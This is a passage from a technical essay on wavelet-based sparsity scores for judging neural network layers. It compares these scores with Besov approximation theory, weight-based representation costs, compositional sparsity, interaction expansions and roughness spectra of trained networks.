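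Correlated features cause a larger discrepancy between a cell's volume and its share of the examples. Suppose a layer contains many copies of one feature with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A tree cuts the first copy at 1/2, the second at 1/4 and the third at 1/8, keeping the lower part each time. The resulting cell holds 1/8 of the examples, but its volume is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. After 15 such cuts on 15 copies, the cell holds 1 in 32,768 examples and its volume is 2^(−120), whereas the same cuts on a single copy would give a volume of 2^(−15). At a volume of 2^(−120), the cell's wavelet is so small that it would have almost no effect on the τ-sparsity for most values of τ.

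The published formulas differ on whether the norm uses volume or a sum over examples. In 2016, Elisha and Dekel defined the squared norm for datasets as a sum over the examples in a cell, although their smoothness theory uses volume. The boosting paper by Dekel and colleagues uses an integral for the theory and a sum over examples for data. In 2017, Elisha and Dekel gave only the volume formula, but they ran an updated version of the 2016 program, so their experiments may have summed over examples.

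The Sparsity Probe formula in Ben-Shaul and Dekel's 2021 paper also uses volume. The guide to their code does not mention the norm, so it doesn't show which version the program uses.

The choice between measuring the norm by volume and by number of examples affects both ways of estimating the index. In the line fit, it changes the order in which wavelets enter the sum. In the eight-point example from the construction of geometric wavelets, the lower right cell has the largest norm by volume, but it ties with the left and right halves by number of examples. The angle method also depends on the overall size of the norms. If the squared norm is a sum over examples and isn't divided by their total number, using 60,000 images instead of 10,000 multiplies the norms by about 2.4, which would change the score just as larger labels do.

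The simplest repair is to replace volume with the share of examples throughout. For trees that predict a constant in each cell, the proof of the error bound still works, because a wavelet's norm is then its height times the square root of the share of examples in its cell. The score would no longer depend on unusual values or on how many copies of a feature a layer has, as long as the tree divides the examples in the same way. Stretching or squeezing any feature without changing the order of its values would also leave the score unchanged.

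A score based on shares of examples depends on the distribution of examples as well as the labels, so it can change when the mix of classes changes. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and one cut isolates a class that makes up 1% of the examples. The wavelet of that class's cell has norm 0.099. A complicated boundary around such a class would hardly affect the score, even if the class were the most important one in practice.

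### Lopsided cuts

The bound on the n-term error requires that every cut leave each child with at most a fraction ρ of its parent. Ordinary decision trees don't enforce this, and when no cut is useful, they tend to cut near the edge of a cell, because the mean of a few labels varies more by chance than the mean of many. Statisticians call this end-cut preference.

A finite tree always satisfies the condition for some ρ below 1, but the constant may be too large to be useful. If a cut separates one example from 49,999 others and we measure cells by their share of examples, ρ is at least 0.99998, so the factor 1/(1 − √ρ) in the proof is at least about 100,000.

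For forests, the condition can fail for every ρ below 1, even if each tree satisfies it on its own. Suppose one tree cuts the unit square at x = 0.2, which leaves a cell of area 0.2 on the left. A second tree cuts at x = 0.5 and then at y = 0.5, so its second-level cells each have area 0.25. The lower left one overlaps the first tree's left cell, so the condition requires it to be smaller than that cell, but it is larger. Separately, the first tree satisfies the condition with ρ = 0.8 and the second with ρ = 0.5.

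The exponent α holds even without the rule across trees. After sorting all the wavelets together and keeping the n largest, one can separately bound the error from each tree's omitted wavelets. The forest's error is at most the average of these bounds. Each bound falls at the rate n^(−α), so the error does too, with a constant that depends on the number of trees.

Within a single tree, the condition excludes a worst case in the proof, where many large wavelets of the same sign lie on nested cells of nearly equal size. Lopsided cuts rarely produce this case, because removing one example from a large cell barely changes the mean of the rest. If a cell has 1,000 examples with a mean label of 0.1 and a cut removes one example with label 1, the mean of the remaining 999 falls by 0.0009, so the wavelet on their cell is tiny.

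Of all the assumptions behind the score, balanced cuts are the easiest to give up. Combining the two wavelets of each cut into one, as in the unbalanced Haar wavelets of Luo, Horiguchi and Ma, makes this assumption unnecessary, because these wavelets are orthonormal however unbalanced the cuts are. The theorem by Xu and colleagues also places no limit on the depth of a tree or the size of its cells.

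### Estimating an exponent from a sample

The smoothness index describes how the error behaves as the number of terms grows without limit, but a sample determines a function only at finitely many points. For example, the labels of 50,000 points on an interval might change only once, from 0 to 1. The simplest function that fits them has one jump and an infinite index. Another function agrees with it at every sampled point but switches between 0 and 1 infinitely often in the gaps, so its index can be close to zero. No method can determine from these labels which function produced them.

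Statisticians have studied this problem through confidence intervals. Mark Low proved in 1997 that an interval that keeps its stated reliability for every function in a rough class can't be much shorter when the function is smooth. An estimator can adapt to unknown smoothness and achieve nearly the best error, but the data don't in general show how small that error is. For example, the networks studied by Lee and colleagues reach the optimal rate without being given the target's smoothness, but this doesn't produce an estimate of it.

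Evarist Giné and Richard Nickl showed in 2010 that the problem disappears for self-similar functions, whose roughness at coarse scales reliably predicts their roughness at fine scales. In a precise sense, most functions of a given smoothness have this property. Marc Hoffmann and Nickl proved in 2011 that reliable confidence bands can adapt between two levels of smoothness only if one excludes the rough functions too close to a smooth one. Adam Bull showed in 2012 that a form of self-similarity is both necessary and sufficient for such bands.

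These theorems concern classical smoothness, and the error is usually measured by its largest value. The obstacle is weaker for mean-square error, where adaptive confidence sets exist without extra conditions over a limited range of smoothness. The example with 50,000 points still applies, because changing a function between samples can change its index without changing the data.

Elisha and Dekel tested their estimator on a disc in the plane, a favourable case because the disc's edge looks nearly straight at every fine scale. The estimate settled fairly quickly as they added points, but this is little evidence of how the estimator performs on functions whose behaviour changes between scales, such as the scanned fingerprint.

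Mild departures from a power law can also affect the measured slope. Suppose the error always lies between c·n^(−α) and 2c·n^(−α). On logarithmic axes, the slope between 10 and 1,000 terms can then differ from α by as much as 0.15. The index of the last CIFAR10 layer was 0.204, so a difference of this size could account for most of it.

High-dimensional data also provide few scales over which to fit a line. Halving the side of every cell in d dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. With 50,000 examples, the cells outnumber the examples after about eight halvings in two dimensions, but after only one or two in ten. Fitting a line to 100 values of n in ten dimensions therefore gives much less information about different scales than one would expect from 100 points.

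One alternative is to define the score as the slope over a stated range of terms and drop the claim about the limit. Another is to report the number of wavelets needed to reach a given error on images that were not used to grow the trees. Both quantities are finite, and one can measure their uncertainty by repeating the calculation with different samples and forests. Neither requires self-similarity, but one can no longer use the Besov theorems to interpret the numbers beyond the measured range.

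### Scores for one set of labels

A layer can simplify one set of labels by discarding the information needed for another. Suppose a layer maps every image to one of ten points according to its correct class. The labels are then constant on ten small boxes, so their index is infinite. The layer also makes it easy to answer any of the 2^10, or 1,024, yes-or-no questions that depend only on the class, such as whether an image shows an animal rather than a vehicle.

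The same layer is useless for finding the colour of a car or the direction a horse faces, because all images of cars have the same features, as do all images of horses. The score for the ten classes does not measure this loss. It is highest for layers that discard everything except the class, so it would be a poor way to choose features for a new task.

A layer's features can make only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings of its inputs simple. By Xu and colleagues' count, there are at most about 2^2,558 ways to divide 50,000 examples into 100 or fewer cells using trees that split on 1,000 features. Assigning 0 or 1 to each cell gives at most about 2^2,658 labellings, out of 2^50,000 possible ones. Any score of the features' quality therefore requires choosing which labellings to test them on.

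Ben-Shaul and Dekel regard this dependence on the labels as an advantage over measures of the features alone. Liao and Maggioni's trees, for instance, describe only where the examples lie, so they would give the same result for any labels.

To judge a layer for wider use, one could score it against many sets of labels and publish every score. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* does something similar, using sparse linear probes for more than 100 properties. An average of the scores would depend on the choice of properties, and a layer with a good average could still have lost the one property that a new task needs.

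## Are wavelets the right building blocks for judging neural networks?

Deep networks can learn the functions in a Besov class about as fast as any method can. The proof builds a network that approximates a sum of wavelet-like blocks, so a function that needs few wavelets also needs few network weights. But some functions that need a million wavelets need only a few dozen network weights. A high wavelet score is therefore stronger evidence that a function is simple for a network than a low score is that it is complex. There are several competing measures of simplicity for the functions that wavelets miss.

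### What networks learn as fast as wavelets do

*Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (Suzuki, 2018) studies how well networks that use the ReLU function, max(a, 0), can approximate functions of d variables with bounded Besov smoothness s, measured in L_p. When p is below 2, s must be greater than d(1/p − 1/2). A network with about N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can approximate any such function with a root-mean-square error of order N^(−s/d). An n-term wavelet approximation also has an error of order n^(−s/d).

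The proof starts with B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. A small sub-network can approximate one bump to within any error ε, with depth that grows only like log(1/ε). An existing theorem on nonlinear approximation shows that a sum of N bumps can approximate the target function if their positions and widths are chosen to fit it, as in an n-term approximation. The network then adds up N sub-networks, one for each bump.

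Learning the function from examples adds more error. Suppose each of n examples gives the function's value at a random point plus Gaussian noise. Using N bumps leaves a squared approximation error of about N^(−2s/d), and noise in the estimated weights adds about N/n. The two are equal when N = n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. No method has a better exponent over the whole class. With s = 1, d = 1 and a million examples, N is 100 and the squared error is about 0.0001.

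On some functions, many standard methods reduce their error more slowly than deep networks as training examples are added. Linear methods, such as kernel ridge regression, predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs, where the weights depend only on the inputs. For one-dimensional functions with smoothness 1 in L_1, Suzuki cites a proof that no linear method can have a squared error below order n^(−1/2), where n is the number of training examples, whereas deep networks reach n^(−2/3). Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at least 100 times as many examples with a linear method and about 32 times as many with a network. The gap disappears when smoothness is measured in L_p with p of 2 or more, since such functions are about equally rough everywhere.

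Hayakawa and Suzuki, in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, explain the gap by proving that a linear method's worst-case error over a class of functions is no smaller than its worst-case error over all weighted averages of those functions. The noise in a linear method's prediction doesn't depend on the target, and the rest of its error depends linearly on the target, so its error on an average of two functions is at most the larger of its errors on the two. A linear method that did well on every function with one jump would therefore also have to do well on averages of thousands of them, which can take almost any shape.

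For piecewise constant functions in this setting, deep networks reach a squared error of order n^(−1), up to logarithmic factors, while linear methods cannot do better than n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.01. A method that can search for the jump can locate it to within about 1/n, the spacing between examples. A linear method has to average over a window of fixed width, which blurs the jump if it is wide and lets in noise if it is narrow.

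Hayakawa and Suzuki also consider functions with sparse wavelet coefficients, using the weak form of τ-sparsity with τ below 1. From n examples, deep networks learn these functions with a squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+1)), up to logarithms, where α = 1/τ − 1/2 is the smoothness index. In this setting, the index determines how many examples a deep network needs to reach a given error, which is what we want from a measure of simplicity.

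Two restrictions weaken the link to measured scores. The theorem requires τ below 1, which means an index above 1/2, but the last hidden layers that Elisha and Dekel scored had indices below 0.3 on MNIST and CIFAR10. Both papers also assume that training finds the network with the smallest error among those with a limited number of nonzero weights. Neither covers gradient descent, the method used to train real networks, and Suzuki names this as an open problem.

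### High dimensions

The rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) is slow when d is large. With s = 1 and d = 10, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes a million times as many examples. Theorists have therefore looked for smoothness conditions that suit functions of many variables.

In *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, Yang and Fan (2026) allow a function to have a different smoothness in each direction. Like Lee and colleagues, they use the overall smoothness s̃, which stays large if the function is rough in only a few directions. They prove that a fully connected network with W neurons per layer and L layers reaches an error of order (WL)^(−2s̃). The theorem requires s̃ to exceed 1/q − 1/p, where smoothness is measured in L_q and error in L_p.

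If the width stays fixed while the depth L grows, the number of weights N is proportional to L and the error falls like N^(−2s̃), twice the wavelet exponent. This is consistent with the metric entropy limit on bits because the weights can have more and more digits. For a function on the plane with smoothness 1 in every direction and a target error of 0.01, a description needs about 10,000 bits, ignoring constants. The network has only about 100 weights, so each must carry about 100 bits, and counting weights understates how much information the network needs.

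Mixed smoothness is a stronger condition than ordinary smoothness. For a function of two variables, ordinary smoothness 2 bounds only derivatives of total order up to 2, while mixed smoothness 2 also bounds the fourth-order derivative that differentiates twice in each variable. Sums of one-variable functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), satisfy the condition if each part is smooth enough. When the target function has mixed smoothness s, networks trained on n samples reach a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+1)) times a power of log n, which is the rate for a single variable apart from the log factor.

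That power depends on d and can be very large. For s = 1 and d = 100, even in the favourable case of Suzuki's bound, the factor includes (log n)^66. With 50,000 examples, this is about 10^68, so the bound is uninformative at that sample size. A second bound avoids the problem but has a slower rate, with an exponent of 0.45 for s = 1 that does not depend on d.

### A function that is cheap with depth

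In *Approximation spaces of deep neural networks*, Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues (2019) asked the converse question of how smooth a function must be if networks with n nonzero weights can approximate it with an error of order n^(−α). They showed that if depth is unlimited, no rate α, however fast, guarantees Besov smoothness of any order s above 0, however small.

A sawtooth shows how this can happen. Let g(x) = 2·max(x, 0) − 4·max(x − 1/2, 0). As x goes from 0 to 1, g(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g twice gives two teeth, applying it three times gives four, and applying it k times gives 2^(k−1). Each application takes one hidden layer of two neurons, so the network has 4k weights.

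With k = 20, the network has 80 weights and its output has 524,288 teeth. All Haar coefficients at the first 20 scales (0 to 19) are zero, because the two halves of each piece have the same mean. At scale 20, each piece covers one side of a tooth, and all 1,048,576 coefficients have the same absolute value. Adding all of them to the best constant approximation only halves its root-mean-square error.

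One cosine wave would capture about 98.6% of this sawtooth's variance, so the example counts against wavelets but not against every fixed dictionary. The sawtooth also has finitely many teeth, so its Haar coefficients eventually fall quickly. Adding up infinitely many sawtooths, with the kth divided by k², gives a function with no Besov smoothness. A network can keep a running total of this sum as it goes deeper, using about seven weights per sawtooth. After K sawtooths the error is about K^(−3/2)/6, so it falls like n^(−3/2), where n is the number of weights.

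This function has a wavelet index of 0. Increasing the number of sawtooths from 10 to 16 halves the network's error and raises its number of weights from about 70 to 112. A wavelet approximation needs about 64 times as many terms for the same improvement, and that factor grows with each further halving. Dividing by a higher power of k can make the network's error shrink at as fast a rate as we like, but the wavelet index remains 0.

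The example requires a deep network. In one dimension, Gribonval and colleagues prove a partial converse for networks with at most L layers. If the error falls like n^(−α), the function has Besov smoothness of about α/⌊L/2⌋, measured in the same L_τ that governs n-term wavelet approximation. For ReLU networks, the result covers smoothness below 2. A network with two or three layers therefore has no advantage in the exponent over suitable wavelets. With ten layers, a network rate of 1 guarantees a wavelet rate of only 0.2.

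The angle method gave a low score to the layer with one feature along which 1,024 cats and dogs alternate. As with a spiral, that score is right if the layer is the last hidden one. But if ten more layers follow, the network can in principle compute the labels easily. If the images lie at multiples of 1/1,024, a sawtooth network with ten hidden layers and 40 weights outputs 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog. Approximation theory doesn't establish whether training would find those weights.

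### The size of the weights

One alternative to counting wavelets is to measure how large a network's weights must be to produce a given function. The size of one particular set of weights isn't a reliable guide, because different weights can produce the same function. The neuron v·max(wx, 0) computes the same function with v = 100 and w = 0.01 as with v = w = 1, but the squares of its weights add up to about 10,000 in the first case and 2 in the second.

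Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define the representation cost of a function as the smallest parameter cost of any network that computes it. They extend the definition to functions that networks can only approach in the limit. Their parameter cost is the sum of squared weights, excluding offsets, divided by the number of layers. Weight decay, a standard training penalty, discourages large values of the same sum.

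With one hidden layer, this cost is closely related to τ-sparsity. Suppose a neuron has input weight w and output weight v. For a fixed product v·w, half of v² + w² is smallest when |v| = |w|, and it then equals |v·w|. If every w is rescaled to length 1 and every v is adjusted to compensate, the minimum cost of the whole network is the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. This is τ-sparsity with τ = 1, for a dictionary of neurons instead of wavelets. For a function of one input, with a linear term left out of the cost, this minimum equals the total change in the function's slope.

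The framework also covers wavelets. If the parameters are wavelet coefficients and the penalty is a weighted sum of their absolute values, Ongie and Parhi recover the norm of a Besov space with p = q = 1, up to constant factors. The theorem requires the smoothness s to exceed d + 1, which excludes functions with jumps. The τ-sparsity used for mean-square error has s = d/2 when τ = 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that matters for class labels.

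The penalty on complexity is different in deeper networks. A network without nonlinear functions multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, so its output depends only on their product J. The smallest penalty for producing J is the sum of σ^(2/L) over its singular values σ, which measure how much J stretches space in different directions. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 1 and the other by 0 has the same sum of squared singular values, 1, as a matrix that stretches both by 0.71.

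| Layers L | One direction | Two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.87 |

As L grows, the cost approaches the rank of the matrix, just as the sum of τ-th powers approaches the number of nonzero terms when τ approaches 0.

Ongie and Parhi prove that the exponent 2/L also applies to ReLU networks. Multiplying a function by c multiplies its cost by |c|^(2/L), because the factor can be split equally among the L layers. The cost of a sum is at most the sum of the costs, because two networks can run side by side and have their outputs added. Raising the cost to the power L/2 therefore gives a quasi-norm, except that constant functions have zero cost. With four layers, the sum of two functions with quasi-norm 1 can have a quasi-norm of up to 4, as with τ-sparsity for τ = 1/2.

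For networks with more than two layers, at least two inputs and at least two outputs, the functions of cost at most 1 do not form a convex set. For example, the functions (max(x₁, 0), 0) and (0, max(x₂, 0)) each have cost 1. Where both inputs are positive, their average scales two directions by 1/2 each, so by a lemma in the paper its cost is at least 2·(1/4)^(1/L), where L is the number of layers. For L = 4 this bound is about 1.41. Weight decay in a deep network therefore favours either function over a blend of the two, much as a small τ favours a few large terms.

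The squared weights needed to represent the sawtooth have a much smaller sum if the network is deep. With 512 teeth, the sawtooth's slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024, changing by 2,048 at each of 1,023 corners. The squared weights add up to about 4.2 million in a network with one hidden layer, but only 382 in the network with ten.

Scoring a layer with this cost would be difficult for two reasons. First, it requires finding the smallest weights that reproduce the labels, and ordinary training gives only an upper bound. Second, the cost is infinite for a function with a jump, because a network with finite weights has a finite slope. For a real dataset, the cost would depend on the gap between the classes. If a cat and a dog are 0.01 apart along a feature and their labels are 0 and 1, the function must have a slope of at least 100 somewhere between them, whereas a decision tree can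 separate them with one cut however close they are.

### Few inputs at each step

A function of many inputs can also be simple because it can be computed in small steps. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions, each with at most a fixed small number of inputs, and the number of these functions grows no faster than a polynomial in d. They argue that this property is why deep networks succeed on problems with thousands of inputs.

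They quote a comparison of shallow and deep networks for such functions. To reach an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters in the worst case, while a deep network with the same arrangement of steps as the function needs d·ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion parameters versus 1,000, ignoring constants. One would expect the exponent 2 from the rate s/d if every step has two inputs and smoothness 1. The error then depends on the number of inputs per step and hardly at all on the total number of inputs.

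A clear example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input features are on. With 16 features, a decision tree needs 65,536 cells, because changing any one feature changes the answer. Yet 15 two-input exclusive-or steps can compute it. A network can do them in four rounds, each halving the number of features that matter. A tree applied after each round would need 256 cells, then 16, 4 and 2.

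Compositional sparsity and wavelet sparsity can describe different aspects of the same network. The parity function is compositionally sparse from the start, and each round of steps makes the remaining function simpler for a tree. If a network's layers carry out the steps of such a composition, we would expect the wavelet score to rise from layer to layer. A dictionary that could represent parity in one term would be a poor choice here because it would not show this progress.

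Compositional sparsity is a very permissive measure of simplicity. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because the calculation can be written as a circuit of polynomially many gates with few inputs each. These functions include good pseudorandom number generators. Ranking functions by simplicity would require finding the smallest number of steps needed to compute each one, and there is no practical way to do that for a map from features to labels.

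The property doesn't guarantee that a network can learn the function, either. The position paper cites a 1986 theorem by Goldreich and colleagues that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of a certain polynomial size from examples of inputs and outputs. Learning becomes feasible if the examples also include the intermediate results and each step is easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this is why it helps language models to write out their reasoning step by step.

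### Interactions between parts of an input

A third alternative describes a model's output on one input, such as a sentence of n words. One masks some of the words and records the output f(S) for the set S of words that remain. There are 2^n such sets. The Möbius expansion writes f(S) as the sum of an interaction I(T) over every set T contained in S. The interactions come from the formula

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) · f(R),

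where the sum runs over all subsets R of T and |T| is the number of words in T.

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of "not good". It gives 0 with both words masked, 2 with only "good" visible, −0.5 with only "not" visible, and −1.5 with both visible. The interaction of "good" is 2, that of "not" is −0.5, and that of the pair is −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −3. The pair's interaction is large and negative because "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

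The Fourier expansion uses one function for each set of words T, equal to 1 if an even number of the words in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. These functions are orthonormal when every mask is equally likely, so the rule linking sorted coefficients to the n-term error holds exactly. In the example, the coefficients are 0 for the constant, −0.25 for "good", 1 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair. Their squares sum to 1.625, the mean square of the four outputs.

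Choosing between these expansions matters as much as choosing between wavelets and curvelets. The table shows what each expansion needs to represent two functions exactly. Both functions take 20 on-or-off features and output 0 or 1.

| Building blocks | All 20 features are on | An odd number are on |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of a decision tree | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| Steps with two inputs | 19 | 19 |
| Möbius terms | 1 | 1,048,575 |
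| Fourier terms | 1,048,576 | 2 |

The Fourier terms for "all 20 features are on" are all tiny. A random mask almost never leaves every feature on, so always predicting 0 has a root-mean-square error of only 0.001. A function can therefore look complex by its exact term count but simple by its approximation error.

If only a few terms matter, one can find them without trying every mask. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result by Negahban and Shah that a polynomial with s terms in n on-or-off variables can be learned from on the order of s²·n samples. For 20 terms and 1,000 variables, that is 400,000 samples, ignoring constants, out of 2^1,000 possible masks.

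Justin Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025 with a method called SPEX. It finds the large Fourier coefficients with an algorithm from the theory of error-correcting codes. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, and SPEX can handle about 1,000. It reproduced the models' outputs on masked texts up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each word separately, but it needed tens of thousands of model runs to explain one text.

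ProxySPEX, a later method from the same group, needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the observation that large interactions among many words usually come with large interactions among some of the same words. It fits boosted decision trees to the masked outputs and extracts the interactions from them. A function that is simple as a tree can also be simple in Fourier terms, because a small tree over binary features has Fourier coefficients whose absolute values add up to a small number.

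Quanshi Zhang's group works with the Möbius expansion. In 2023, Qihan Ren, Zhang and colleagues proved that only a small share of its 2^n interactions can be large if the model meets three conditions. Roughly, the model must have no interactions of very high order, and its average confidence must rise as more of the input is revealed and not fall too quickly as the input is masked. The proof explains why sparse interactions might appear in many models, but the conditions concern behaviour on masked inputs, which can be unlike anything the model saw in training.

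Interaction expansions explain a model's own output near one input, while the wavelet score concerns the correct labels across a whole training set. One could combine the two by turning a layer's features on and off, but this would require a rule for what "off" means for a feature with continuous values.

### Measuring a trained network scale by scale

The theorems about Besov classes assume that a function is smooth and derive what networks can do with it. In *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, Kim and Kratsios (2026) measure the roughness of trained networks directly. They choose a response, such as the score of the correct class, and see how much it changes when they shift the input by steps of a given length. They repeat this with a series of lengths, each half the one before, and call the resulting values a roughness spectrum.

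At each length r, they take the m-th difference of the response at many inputs and in many random directions, and compute its average L_p size. They multiply this size by r^(−s) to make different lengths comparable, then combine the results into one number, R, using a sum of q-th powers. Computing R requires only running the network, without wavelets or trees. Their main theorem is that R plus the L_p size of the function equals its Besov norm of smoothness s, up to constant factors that don't depend on the function.

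The theorem assumes that the inputs fill a cube whose opposite faces are joined, which photographs don't do, and that their density lies between two positive constants. It also assumes that all directions are equally likely, the steps run through infinitely many scales, s is below m, and p is at least 1. The condition on p excludes many of the spaces that matter for sparsity, because the Besov space that matches an index α has p = τ, which is at least 1 only if α is at most 1/2. The theorem's constants may also depend on the dimension.

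Kim and Kratsios argue that a single smoothness number doesn't show the scale at which a function varies. Smoothness is commonly measured with the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, or the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at a point. The ramp f(x) = x and a sawtooth with 512 teeth of height 1/1,024 both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but moving the input by 0.3 changes the ramp by 0.3 and the sawtooth by at most 0.001. Both also have a second derivative of zero wherever it exists, even though the sawtooth has more than a thousand corners.

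The first experiments used 80 trained image classifiers in four groups: ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a wider residual network on CIFAR10, and a vision transformer on CIFAR10. The response was the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Across six ways of training the CIFAR10 networks, relative roughness differed by a factor of at most 1.3 at the largest step. At a step of 1/4, it differed by a factor of 11 in random directions and 13 in directions of fine detail. The ranking of the networks also changed with the step.

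They then added a training penalty on the second differences of the margin. On CIFAR10, ResNet-18 classified 71.2% of noisy test images correctly with this penalty, compared with 63.4% with a method that seeks flat regions of the training loss and 62.3% with a penalty on the slope. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. On CIFAR100, the penalty reduced roughness in fine-detail directions from 0.48 to 0.13, and accuracy on noisy images rose. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the training loss nearly doubled, from 12.4 to 23.6, which is usually taken as a sign of a less robust network.

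The vision transformer fits this explanation less well. Its accuracy on noisy images rose by 6.5 points, but its measured roughness stayed at 0.06, so the penalty must also work in some way other than lowering measured roughness.

The language-model experiments concern quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Under a fixed budget, some blocks of layers keep 8 bits per weight and the others get 4. To choose between them, Kim and Kratsios quantize one block at a time, measure how much the model's prediction error rises, and keep 8 bits for the blocks with the largest rise. This rule gave better predictions than HAWQ-V2, which uses the Hessian, in all 14 settings tested (seven models with two budgets each). Compared with HAWQ-V2, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 12.01 to 11.40 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 7.13 to 7.10 for Qwen2.5-14B.

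These 14 results support measuring at the right scale, but they do not measure Besov smoothness. The score is the difference in loss for an error of one size in one direction. Its success is not surprising, because it is close to the quantity it is meant to predict. A test with scaled-down errors is more informative. In seven models, the score's rank correlation with the true damage to each block averaged 0.92 with full-size errors and 0.53 with errors one sixteenth as large. Two Hessian measures averaged 0.59 and 0.70, though they perturb the weights, not the features between blocks as the scaled errors do.

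Like other single numbers, the wavelet index discards information, as the scanned fingerprint showed. Reporting the sizes of a layer's wavelets at each level would preserve that information.

Finite differences could not directly replace the index, however, because they require a function's value at a shifted point, and the correct label is known only for the features of actual images. One can shift a layer's features and run the rest of the network, but that measures the network's own output, which can be a simple function of the features even when the correct label is not.
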